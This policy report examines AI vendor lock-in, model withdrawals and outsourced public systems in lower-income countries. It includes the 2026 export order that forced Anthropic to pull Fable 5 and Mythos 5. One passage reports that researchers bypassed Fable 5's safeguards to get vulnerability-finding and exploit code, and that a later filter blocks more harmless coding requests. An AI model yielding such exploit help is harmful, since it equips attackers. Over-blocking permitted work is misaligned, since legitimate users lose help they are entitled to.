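Lost skills are probably the easiest of these effects to overlook, because they don't appear on an invoice. In *The State as Tenant*, an essay on governments' use of cloud computing, Commuri (2026) argues that a government's expertise, data and working practices become so tied to one platform that it has "transferred a capacity". Commuri defines lock-in as one minus demonstrated substitutability. On that definition, a deployer that has two suppliers but no tested way of moving between them is still locked in.

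Good measurements of migration costs are scarce. In the best-known recent case, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. About three months later, the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). That is fairly quick, but the department had an incentive to make the move sound easy, and up to a third of the work may have remained despite its enormous budget.

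Instructions tuned to one model may not suit another. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of changing only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation. One model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points, and the formats that suited one model did not reliably suit another. Newer models are probably less sensitive to formatting, but a deployer that changes models still has to start its test history again.

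### Retired models and revised terms

Besides updating a model silently, a developer can retire it and force deployers to switch. Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, which is about 43 working days. Judging 30,000 test cases on the replacement takes 1,000 hours, so three people would have to work on it full-time for the whole notice period.

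Developers can also change the terms of access. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so it could investigate misuse. A clinic that forbids its suppliers to store patient data would have had to use another model.

Access to Fable 5 through paid subscriptions was uncertain for weeks. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had extended it three times by mid-July, twice within one week. Anthropic then made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) attributes this mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, since few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without the developer's best model. A utility that had to pay $3,000,000 to leave its vendor would have had much less influence than these subscribers, who could leave easily.

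### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could do the same.

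At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign-national employees. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to a customer's legal complaint described in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

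Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Buying through a cloud host did not protect customers, because Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions", as The Star's *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Lawfare describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who prompts a model never sees its weights or code, and that US export rules have treated cloud computing as a service they don't cover. The motive was also disputed, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that some people blamed Anthropic's sharing of a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company, while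 others blamed its quarrel with the Pentagon. These doubts didn't help customers on the Friday evening, because a vendor facing criminal penalties will usually comply with an order before contesting it.

Foreign governments had to negotiate with Washington because Anthropic could not restore access by itself. Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU opened talks with the White House. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Tech Policy Press reports that this included their foreign employees. Anthropic describes those organizations as American, so allied cyber defenders who had lost access had to keep waiting.

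The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 took longer. Seers wrote in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that in mid-July Anthropic had only begun supplying it outside the United States, and the biggest British banks had no date for getting it. Most British banks had never had access to Mythos.

Fable 5 also came back with a stricter filter. The filter blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. A customer that had tested an agent on 11 June therefore needed to test it again in July.

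### Who bore the loss

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The damage was probably limited, though. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, AI Frontiers expected only a modest economic effect in the short run. Customers had had the models for three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Teams that had not tied their software to a single model could switch to Opus 4.8 (cloudmagazin, 2026). The same order would have done far more harm if it had applied to a model that hospitals had relied on for a year.

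Customers seem to have borne most of any loss. Legion LegalTech, a US company with software developers in Canada, complained of losing "the latest tool at the centre of its development", as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5. But Legion sued the US government, with which it had no contract. In such cases, US courts can generally set aside an unlawful order but not award damages for it, and the government withdrew this order a week later anyway.

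A claim against Anthropic would have been difficult. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) warns that most agreements with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation. Anthropic's business terms also exclude liability for lost profits. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, but these would cover little of the cost of stalled work.

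Anthropic must have lost some sales too. Its prospectus warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A deployer outside the United States should probably plan for that as well. The US government had no obligation to explain its action to such a deployer, and the vendor had a good excuse for not providing the service it owed.

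### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, makes it easier to leave cloud and other hosted data services, probably including most hosted agents. A vendor can require at most two months' notice from a departing customer. It must then normally complete the switch within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer can take its data in a machine-readable format. From 12 January 2027, the vendor can't charge for the switch, though it may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for custom-made services and small providers.

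The Act helps the utility move its data much more than it helps it move the agent's behavior. The utility could take its billing records and the agent's outputs, but not the model's weights, and the integrator could withhold its own standing instructions as a trade secret. In the example, the Act could remove at most the $400,000 cost of converting data. Leaving would still cost $2,600,000, so the vendor could worsen its terms by $520,000 a year instead of $600,000.

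### Exit clauses and escrow

The utility can negotiate better terms before it signs, while other integrators are still competing for the contract. It could ask for a year's notice before a model is retired, a period when the old and new versions both run, fixed-price help with leaving, and the right to leave without penalty if the vendor changes its terms. It should also ask to own the instructions and test cases written for its agent, since recreating them is a large part of the cost of moving.

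Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, wants governments that buy AI for military use to forbid vendors to withdraw service unilaterally during a conflict. Such a clause would bind a vendor that chose to withdraw, but it couldn't override an order from the vendor's government. A contract can still settle who pays if the government orders a withdrawal. For instance, fees could stop immediately, and the integrator could cover part of the cost of moving to another model. An integrator that agreed to this would have a reason to keep a second model ready.

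Under source-code escrow, an older protection, the vendor deposits its code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. This works reasonably well for software that the customer can run on its own computers. But the code for a hosted agent mostly sends requests to someone else's model, and is of little use once that model is gone. An integrator can't deposit weights it doesn't have, and a developer is unlikely to hand over its most valuable asset to reassure one utility. Even if it did, the utility would need suitable servers and people able to run them. The integrator could more realistically deposit its instructions, tools, settings and test cases. These would help the utility hire another integrator, provided the release conditions include the loss of the model as well as bankruptcy.

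### A second supplier

The utility could also keep a second model ready by writing instructions that work with either model and running its regular tests on both. If this cut the cost of the first two items in the table from $1,600,000 to $400,000, leaving would cost $1,800,000, and the vendor's room to worsen its terms would fall to $360,000 a year. If the utility expected the vendor to use all of its room, keeping the second model ready would be worth up to $240,000 a year. If it expected the vendor to use less, the second model would be worth less, apart from its value as insurance against a sudden withdrawal.

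The utility would have to test the switch occasionally, perhaps by giving the second model a day's billing work without letting it issue any orders. It should also check where both suppliers are based, because two American developers are exposed to the same kind of order. Harriet Rees, a British government adviser on AI in banking, told Seers that Britain should build relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. Gupta warns that using several suppliers can make it unclear who is accountable. If two models each handle part of the clinic's account, each developer can blame the other's product, so it is simpler to use one model and keep the other in reserve.

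### Open-weight models

A deployer that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using that version for as long as it likes, because the developer can't retire it remotely and a new export order can't switch off a copy already running in another country. The deployer can also inspect the weights. Digital Today reported that after Anthropic's withdrawal, some companies began to look again at models they could run themselves.

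But the deployer then has to run the model securely, install fixes and notice when something goes wrong. The licenses for these models usually disclaim all warranties, so the deployer is unlikely to recover anything from the developer. A utility that couldn't test a vendor's agent is unlikely to manage that work alone, but it could pay a hosting firm to run the model.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model run by a hosting firm | Open-weight model run by the deployer |
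|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outside specialist examine the weights? | Only if the developer agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Who can cut off access? | The developer, its cloud host or a government | The host or its government, but the deployer can take the same model elsewhere | Nobody remotely |
| What skills does the deployer need? | Testing and supervision | The same, plus checks that the host is running the right model | All of these, plus running and securing the model |
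| Who has a contractual duty to the deployer? | The developer or integrator, up to a cap | The host, usually for the service and not the model's behavior | Usually nobody |

The middle option is probably the best of the three for a small deployer, if an open-weight model is good enough for the job. The published weights also let the deployer check whether the host has altered the model. The deployer can buy the finished agent from an integrator, so that it again has someone to complain to. But EU product liability law exempts the model's developer if it released the model outside any commercial activity. The integrator would then have nobody further up the chain to share liability with, and would presumably include that risk in its price.

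## Government digital systems run by vendors in lower-income countries

In several lower-income countries, outside firms run public systems that the government can't easily inspect or replace. A group of companies owns the platform that Kenya's national health insurance scheme depends on. In South Africa, the Constitutional Court had to keep an unlawful contract running because only the contractor could pay about 17 million social grants.

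Among the cases below, only a welfare program in the Indian state of Telangana and the model that sets Kenyan health premiums use machine learning. The others involve ordinary software, so they apply to AI only by analogy. None of the cases involves an AI agent or misaligned behavior.

### How Kenya sets health premiums

Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, replaced its public health insurer with the Social Health Authority (SHA) in October 2024. Households pay 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings (about $2.30) a month, according to Radio Generation's *SHA defends Means Testing Model amid scrutiny over health contributions*. But 83% of workers are in the informal economy and have no reliable income records. For them, SHA uses proxy means testing, which predicts income from 43 facts about the household, such as its roof, its toilet and whether it owns a radio. KEMRI-Wellcome's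 *Identifying the Poor for Health Insurance Subsidies* (2024) explains that the same method identifies the households whose premiums the government pays.

Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how the investigative newsroom rebuilt the model with Africa Uncensored and the Guardian. Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) ignored their request for information until the country's Ombudsman ordered it to respond. It then disclosed the formula and the list of variables but not their weights. To estimate the weights, the reporters obtained the 2021 government survey of about 17,000 households that SHA had used. They fitted separate formulas for urban and rural households on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. Academics at three universities reviewed the work.

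Lighthouse Reports compared the model's predictions of household consumption with the survey's records. The model overestimated consumption for 80% of the poorest households and was about right for 16%. It underestimated consumption for more than 60% of the richest. Of the households actually in the poorest 40%, the model placed 39% above that group. Of those actually in the poorest quarter, it placed more than half above that quarter.

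The reconstruction may differ from the model SHA runs, because SHA may have added steps it did not disclose. Some real applicants may also misreport what they own when they fill in the online form. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the direction of the error is in little doubt, because it follows from the method.

### Why the errors fall on the poor

SHA's formula is a regression that predicts the logarithm of a household's consumption, and a regression's predictions vary less than the actual values. *R*², the share of the variation that the formula explains, was 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. If a household's log consumption is *d* below the average, its predicted value will typically be only about *R*² × *d* below. A household that consumes a fraction *k* of the average will therefore typically have a predicted consumption of about *k* to the power *R*²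 times the average, and pay about *k* to the power (*R*² − 1) times the correct premium.

| Household's consumption | Typical premium, rural | Typical premium, urban |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the average | 2.1 times the correct amount | 1.6 times |
| Half the average | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| Twice the average | 0.7 times | 0.8 times |
| Four times the average | 0.5 times | 0.6 times |

These figures leave out the minimum premium, which adds to the burden on the poor. A household earning less than about Sh10,900 a month pays more than 2.75% of its income even if the model predicts that income perfectly. Better data would reduce the errors, but careful programming alone would not remove them.

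The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026) describes Peris Nduta, a mother of four who washes clothes for a living in Nairobi. She broke her leg and needed an operation. Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA) set her premium at Sh650 a month and asked for a year's payment, Sh7,800, in advance. Premiums are 2.75% of income, so hers implies an income of about Sh23,600 a month. Her friends raised less than half the money, and the hospital sent her home for a week before operating.

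### What the designers knew

David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the early design for Palladium, a consultancy funded by the US government's aid agency. He told the reporters that the government had to choose between misjudging the poor and the rich, and chose to get the rich right. He reasoned that a rich person whose premium is too low will never complain, while a poor person whose premium is too high can appeal. This reasoning depends on appeals working, and Lighthouse Reports describes a pregnant woman, Florence Atieno, whose appeal failed without any explanation.

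IDinsight, a data consultancy, reviewed the model shortly before the launch. According to The Elephant, IDinsight called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and warned that the survey was out of date and included too few very poor households. It proposed changes that it expected to improve predictions for low-income households by 7%, with no guarantee of an overall improvement. When the reporters tested the changes, accuracy for low-income households fell from 54% to 47%.

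Everyone involved had a reply, or none.

- IDinsight said that it had given technical recommendations and new data, and that continuously improving the model was outside its contract.
- Safaricom, the telecoms company that was to implement the changes with SHA's staff, did not answer questions about whether it had done so.
- SHA did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. After publication it defended the model as equitable and protective of low-income households, as Nyambura (2026), in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*, reported. It pointed out that Colombia and Indonesia also use proxy means tests and that 54% of formally employed members now pay less than before.

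SHA's defense doesn't address the finding. The poorest Kenyans can still be paying too much even though many countries use the method, and lower premiums for people with payslips don't show whether people without them are overcharged. President William Ruto told parliament in November 2026 that 33.7 million people had registered, according to Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026), but registration isn't the same as cover. In May, The Elephant put the number paying regularly at 5 million out of more than 20 million.

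The premium model is also far easier to inspect than a language model. It multiplies each of 43 numbers by a weight and adds the results, which a spreadsheet can do. SHA could have published the weights and let every household check its own bill. The public could not inspect the model because SHA, the deployer, kept it secret, and a right to audit the vendor would not have changed that.

### Who owns Kenya's health platform

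SHA's premiums and claims run on a larger digital system that the health ministry bought from a consortium including Safaricom for Sh104.8 billion, about $810 million. The December 2024 *Report of the Auditor-General on State Department for Medical Services* found that the ministry had chosen the consortium without competition and had not budgeted for the purchase. The contract did not state how many health facilities would get the system, or how many workers the Sh7 billion for training and support would cover.

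The consortium hosts the system and keeps ownership of the software and all intellectual property. The state gets only the infrastructure. Disputes go to arbitration in London. The auditors also read the contract as forbidding the ministry to develop a competing system, but the clause they quote only bars it from *using its access* to the system to build one. The ministry might therefore be allowed to build a rival from scratch, but it would have to train its programmers without letting them look at the system its hospitals use. Commuri's test of lock-in is whether the customer has shown that it can substitute another supplier, and that would be very hard to show under this contract.

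The consortium proposed to recover the money over ten years through fees of 2.5% on members' contributions, 5% on hospitals' claims and 1.5% on a system for tracing medical products. It projected revenue of Sh111 billion, so a shortfall of only 6% would leave the fees below the contract price. The auditors found no survey supporting the projection.

The regulations that followed set the fee on claims at 2%, capped at Sh5,000. Kahenda's *SHA's 2 per cent hospital deduction sparks court battle over digital project* reports that hospitals challenged the fee in court. In November 2026, in a case brought by a surgeon, the High Court held the fee unconstitutional because the government had not properly consulted the public. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that Justice Reuben Nyakundi nevertheless left the fee in force for 120 days, because the platform handles about 26,000 claims a day and losing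 the money could disrupt care. He ordered no refunds. He also held no official personally liable, because the surgeon had not proved a loss from unlawful spending.

Kenya has had similar trouble with a means test for university students. The Office of the Auditor-General's *Auditor-General's Summary Report on National Government 2023/2024* (2025) records that a new funding system sorted applicants into five bands by financial need, partly using inaccurate data from the applicants. The High Court struck down the system as discriminatory in December 2024, and the public bodies running it appealed.

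### The eCitizen payment platform

Kenyans pay for passports, licenses and many other public services through eCitizen. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, funded the platform and hired Webmasters Kenya to build it. According to Nation's *e-Citizen flaws exposed*, the corporation gave the Treasury all the assets, including the source code, in 2017. But in January 2023 the ICT ministry signed a new handover agreement with Webmasters, which suggested to auditors that control had gone back to the vendor. Nobody explained how this happened, and the Treasury withheld documents that the auditors needed.

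The Treasury's top official, Chris Kiptoo, insisted that the state owns and controls the eCitizen platform. Nation's *State insists it owns eCitizen* notes that he could not explain how it had ended up with Webmasters. His claim could be partly true, since a government may hold legal title to a program that only the vendor's engineers can change. But legal title would do little to help the government restore payments if they stopped.

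Eastleigh Voice's *Audit flags Sh44.8bn mystery on eCitizen, exposes weak controls and vendor grip* reports that auditors could not verify who had received Sh44.8 billion collected in 2023/24, because the government's revenue statements did not match eCitizen's records. Citizen Digital's *Auditor-General flags billions in unaccounted funds on eCitizen platform* puts questionable transactions at Sh9.6 billion, and adds that the Treasury had no service agreements with the firms that collected the payments. Both figures mostly reflect how little the government could check, and no one has shown that either amount was stolen.

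In March 2026 the Auditor-General recommended that Webmasters hand over the eCitizen platform unconditionally (Tongola, 2026, *Hand over eCitizen platform to State*). In August the World Bank barred the company and its director, James Ayugi, from its projects for at least five years over work in Somalia that did not involve eCitizen. The Bank found that they had misrepresented the availability of key experts (Odongo, 2026, *From fraud to audit obstruction*) and had obstructed its right to audit them by not properly answering requests for documents (Citizen Digital, *World Bank sanctions eCitizen director James Ayugi and his company*). The Bank could enforce its audit right by excluding the company from future contracts worldwide, but Kenya still needed the company to keep the platform working.

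By October the Treasury had a plan to run eCitizen itself and a system for seeing what the platform collects (Githinji, *National Treasury pushes new regulations, plan to run e-Citizen*). The High Court has since ordered the government to preserve the platform's records (Gitonga, *Court orders preservation of eCitizen records amid Sh9.4b audit questions*). The order came late, because some of the audit questions date from 2017.

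### South Africa's grant payments

South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, pays social grants to pensioners, people with disabilities and the carers of poor children. In 2012 its social security agency, SASSA, hired Cash Paymaster Services (CPS) for five years to register and pay recipients. CPS recorded recipients' fingerprints and voices, ran the payment system and charged R16.44 per recipient a month, or about R10 billion in total.

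AllPay, a losing bidder, challenged the award. In November 2013 the Constitutional Court ruled it unlawful, partly because SASSA had changed its requirements for biometric checks late in the tender without making clear what it wanted. Canceling the contract at once would have left millions of people without money for food, so the Court suspended its ruling. In April 2014 it ordered SASSA to run the tender again. SASSA did so, rejected all the bids and promised to pay the grants itself from April 2017.

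A few weeks before that date, SASSA was still not ready, and Black Sash, a human rights organization, went to the Constitutional Court. In *Black Sash Trust v. Minister of Social Development* (2017), the Court ordered SASSA and CPS to continue for another 12 months on the same terms. CPS's sister companies had been selling loans and other products to grant recipients, so the Court also barred anyone from using the payment data for marketing, or even from inviting recipients to agree to such use.

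Courts eventually held both sides accountable. The Court ordered the minister, Bathabile Dlamini, to personally pay a fifth of the legal costs, and in 2022 a magistrate convicted her of lying to the inquiry into her conduct. Courts also ordered CPS to repay, with interest, R316 million that SASSA had wrongly paid it for re-registering recipients. But CPS went into liquidation in 2020, so SASSA may recover little of the money.

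The payments returned to public control during 2018, when the South African Post Office took them over, and most grants continued to arrive. But public control brought its own failures. In 2020 the *Sunday Times* of South Africa reported that employees of Postbank, the Post Office's banking division, had copied a master encryption key, forcing the bank to replace about 12 million cards at a cost of roughly R1 billion, about three times what the courts had ordered CPS to repay.

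### When a private firm owes public duties

The second *AllPay* judgment, in 2014, explains why a court could order a private company to keep providing a public service. South Africa's constitution treats any institution that performs a public function under legislation as an "organ of state". The judges held that CPS qualified because of the work it did, regardless of who owned it. Recipients had a constitutional right to social assistance, and CPS was the "gatekeeper" that controlled whether they received it. CPS had chosen to do this work for pay, and people had come to depend on it. It therefore had to continue after its contract was found invalid, at least until someone else could take over.

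The judgment also limits the duty. CPS had no right to profit from an unlawful contract, but the Court did not expect it to work at a loss. Only the operations and finances that depended on the public function became open to public scrutiny, not the rest of its business. This limit is a useful answer to the usual objection that public duties would expose a vendor's trade secrets and its dealings with other customers.

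Other countries' courts have been less willing to treat private contractors as performing public functions. In *YL v. Birmingham City Council* (2007), Britain's highest court held by three votes to two that a private care home was not performing a public function when it looked after residents whose places a council had arranged and paid for. The majority regarded the home as an ordinary business selling a service. Parliament changed the law for care homes the next year but left the courts to decide when other private contractors perform public functions.

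### Whether the duty would reach an AI vendor

The South African reasoning fits some AI vendors much better than others.

| What the Court relied on | The firms hosting Kenya's health platform | The integrator of the utility's agent | The model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm agreed to perform a public function | Yes | Yes, if the utility is public and the agent issues orders itself | Usually not |
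| It controls whether people receive something they have a right to | Largely, for insured care | Partly | Only indirectly |
| People depend on this particular firm | Yes | After a year or two | Yes, but neither they nor the developer may know it |

Kenya's consortium is the closest match. The South African doctrine may be unnecessary there, because Kenya's Fair Administrative Action Act of 2015 applies to private bodies whose decisions affect a person's legal rights. If a hospital's claim went missing in the platform, the hospital could argue that the consortium had a duty to give it reasons.

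The integrator is a harder case. If its agent only drafts disconnection orders for the utility's staff to approve, the integrator is selling a tool. If the integrator hosts the agent and the agent issues the orders itself, the integrator has some of the control that CPS had. The clinic could then request the records about its own disconnection, though probably not the agent's entire code.

Extending the duty to a model developer seems wrong in most cases. The developer sells the same model to thousands of customers and never agreed to supply electricity. Under a duty to continue, it would also have to keep an old model available for as long as any public body relied on it, which could be expensive and, if the model had a security flaw, dangerous. The duty would be more reasonable for a developer that contracts directly with a government for a particular public service.

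Even a duty that applies may be difficult to enforce. CPS was a South African company, so its managers had to obey a South African court. A developer in another country might not have to. When the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, no foreign judge could have ordered the company to keep them running. The doctrine also offers recipients little compensation. It kept the grants going, which mattered most, but it was never designed to compensate people for losses such as missed meals.

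### Telangana's missing ration cards

In Telangana, a state in lower-middle-income India, the Samagra Vedika program links a person's records across many government databases to find people who shouldn't be receiving welfare, such as ration cards, which entitle poor households to subsidized food. Posidex, a Hyderabad company, supplied the matching software, which uses machine learning to estimate whether two differently spelled records belong to the same person.

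*How an algorithm denied food to thousands of poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation by Al Jazeera and the Reporters' Collective, examines software that led the state to cancel ration cards. Telangana canceled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019, often without notice, although the software was not responsible for all of them. In one case, it matched a rickshaw puller to a car owner with a similar name. The rickshaw puller's widow, Bismillah Bee, spent years trying to get the family's card back.

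In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancellations in the field. The reporters calculated from the early results that officials had wrongly canceled at least 7.5% of the cards. If the same share applied to all 1.86 million cards, about 140,000 households would have lost food they were entitled to, but the people who asked for a recheck may not have been typical.

When the reporters asked for the source code, the state refused, saying that Posidex held the rights to it. But the state had the data and made the decisions, so it could have explained any cancellation by showing the two records that the software had linked. Those records would be more useful than the code to a family trying to correct a mistake. With them, a field officer could have seen within minutes that a man who pulled a rickshaw didn't own the car.

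### Passports in Malawi and India

Malawi hired Techno Brain in 2019 to supply electronic passports. The attorney general canceled the contract in 2021 over alleged irregularities, but the government kept using the system. In early 2024 it stopped printing passports. President Lazarus Chakwera told parliament that hackers had taken over the system and were demanding a ransom, which he refused to pay. Critics suspected that the real cause was the dispute with the supplier. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, which limits the conclusions the case can support. On either account, though, the government had ended the contract without making sure it could run the system itself.

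India's passport service is a more encouraging example. Since 2010, Tata Consultancy Services has supplied the technology and run the front desks at the country's passport centers, while government officers still verify applicants and decide who gets a passport. India's foreign ministry kept ownership and strategic control of the data and other core assets, and later chose Tata again for the next version of the system. Most of the evidence that the service works well comes from the ministry and the company, so it is weaker than an independent audit. But the division of work resembles the one suggested earlier for the utility's agent.

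### Comparing the cases

| System | Machine learning? | Who controlled the code and data | Who managed to examine it | Who had to answer | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, health premiums | Yes | SHA held the formula, and Safaricom had a part in running it | IDinsight, then journalists with the Ombudsman's help | Nobody so far | Overcharged households, total unknown |
| Kenya, health platform | Not a central part | The consortium owns the software | The Auditor-General, mainly the contract | The government, which must redo the fee | Sh104.8 billion contract |
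| Kenya, eCitizen | No | Disputed between the state and Webmasters | The Auditor-General, without some documents | Nobody so far | Sh44.8 billion that auditors could not trace |
| South Africa, grants | No | CPS ran the system and held biometric data | Courts and auditors | The minister and CPS | About R10 billion contract, R316 million to repay |
| Telangana, ration cards | Yes | The state held the data, Posidex the code | No outsider saw the code | The state, which had to recheck cards | Lost food rations, total unknown |
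| Malawi, passports | No | Disputed | No public findings | Nobody clearly | Weeks without new passports |
| India, passports | No | The ministry | The ministry | No comparable failure | Not comparable |

These cases are not a representative sample. Auditors and journalists look for systems that fail, and payment systems that work don't lead to lawsuits. Kenya appears three times partly because its Auditor-General publishes detailed reports and its Ombudsman can force an agency to reply. A country with weaker oversight may have worse systems but fewer documented failures. These cases can't be used to estimate how often outsourced systems fail, or whether they fail more often than systems that governments build themselves.

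Courts found a vendor's funding unlawful in Kenya and a vendor's contract unlawful in South Africa, but let both arrangements continue because stopping them would have hurt the people the law was protecting. A vendor that becomes hard to replace can count on this, and may have less to fear from breaking procurement rules than a small supplier would. South Africa reduced this advantage by making its social security agency, SASSA, report to the Constitutional Court every three months while it prepared a replacement. Kenya's High Court has asked for monthly reports on progress in legalizing the platform's fee, but not on finding another way to run the platform.

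## Electricity, telecoms and payment networks run by outside firms in lower-income countries

Private firms that run power and water utilities in developing countries tend to operate them more efficiently than governments do, but they don't clearly invest more or charge less. A government that hands over operations may also lose the ability to check who controls the system. After thieves used an international payment network to steal $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, the bank, the network and the New York Fed disputed who was responsible, and the bank's lawsuit over the money is still undecided. These cases involve the kind of organization that might buy an AI agent, and vendors that are often abroad, though none of them involves an AI agent.

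### What changed when private firms took over

The World Bank study *Does Private Sector Participation Improve Performance in Electricity and Water Distribution?* (Gassner, Popov and Pushak, 2009) compared 301 utilities that private firms had begun to run with 926 that remained state-run. The utilities were in 71 developing and transition economies, and most of the data came from 1992 to 2004.

Governments don't choose utilities for privatization at random, so a simple comparison could mislead. Gassner and colleagues used two methods to address this. One covered all the utilities and adjusted for each one's lasting characteristics and existing growth trend. The other matched privately run utilities with similar state-owned ones and compared how much each group changed. If losses fell from 20% to 15% at the privately run utilities and from 20% to 18% at the state-owned ones, the estimated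 effect of private operation would be a drop of three percentage points, not five. The study reports only results that both methods confirmed.

| Measure | Change relative to state-owned utilities |
|---|---|
| Staff | 24% fewer in electricity, 22% fewer in water |
| Sales per worker | 32% higher in electricity, 18% higher in water under concessions |
| Bill collection rate | 45% higher in electricity |
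| Electricity lost in distribution | 11% lower where the government sold a majority stake but not the whole utility |
| Daily hours of water supply | 41% higher |
| Household prices | No systematic change, except under electricity concessions |
| Investment | Higher per worker in electricity utilities that governments sold, otherwise unclear |

Most of the gain in electricity sales per worker seems to come from having fewer workers. If a utility sells the same amount with 24% fewer staff, sales per worker rise by 1/0.76 − 1, or about 32%, which is the increase in the table. This is a saving, but it doesn't mean that more people get electricity.

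The rise in bill collection is also hard to judge, because a utility can collect more by sending accurate bills or by disconnecting people sooner, and the collection rate doesn't distinguish between the two. An AI agent that raised collections by cutting off clinics would score well on this measure.

Gassner and colleagues ask where the savings went if neither prices nor investment clearly changed. Prices may have been so far below cost that the savings only reduced government subsidies. Or the operators may have kept the savings as profit. The researchers consider this possible because new regulators often lacked the capacity to supervise these contracts.

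A later World Bank study, *Rethinking Power Sector Reform in the Developing World* (Foster and Rana, 2020), reached a more cautious conclusion about ownership, finding that private distribution companies generally performed well but the best state-owned ones did about as well.

### Which contracts and regulators worked

The type of contract affects an operator's incentives. Under a management contract, the government keeps the assets and pays a firm to run them. Under a concession, the firm controls the assets for a fixed period and keeps the revenue. Management contracts and leases generally don't require the operator to invest, and Gassner and colleagues found that the public owner didn't invest more under them either, even when operations improved. An integrator that runs an AI agent for a monthly fee is in much the same position as a management contractor. New versions of the agent may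 go untested if the contract doesn't say who pays for testing.

The study did not test whether regulators made a difference, but some of the earlier research it reviews did. Wallsten (2001) studied telecoms in 30 African and Latin American countries and found that privatization improved access and lowered prices only when it came with more competition and an independent regulator. Fink, Mattoo and Rathindran (2002) used data from 86 developing countries and found the largest improvements where there was independent regulation.

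J. Luis Guasch studied about 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004). The parties renegotiated 17% of contracts where a regulator already existed and 61% where none did. They renegotiated 18% of contracts that set performance targets and 70% of those that prescribed particular investments. Some of these differences reflect the industry, since water concessions were renegotiated far more often than electricity ones. Still, an operator that expects to renegotiate can bid low and ask for more later, and a government without a regulator may be unable to tell whether the request is justified.

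Performance targets work for an AI agent only when the outcome happens often enough to measure. A utility can hold its integrator to a monthly target for correct bills. For harms too rare to show up in monthly figures, such as disconnecting a clinic, the contract also has to require specific precautions.

A regulator also needs the government to respect its powers, and Foster and Rana found that in practice many governments did not. A regulator that can't set an electricity price is unlikely to be able to make a foreign AI vendor hand over its test records.

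### Who can switch off the Philippine grid

The Philippines, a lower-middle-income country, handed operation of its transmission grid to the National Grid Corporation of the Philippines (NGCP) in 2009. State Grid, a Chinese state company, owns 40% of NGCP, and Filipino investors own the rest. A government agency, TransCo, oversees NGCP.

Robles reported that in November 2019 TransCo's president, Melvin Matibag, told senators there was a "possibility" that engineers in China could cut power to the whole of the Philippines. Matibag also said TransCo's own access to the system was limited. According to the ASEAN Centre for Energy, senators heard that the country could restore power within 24 to 48 hours.

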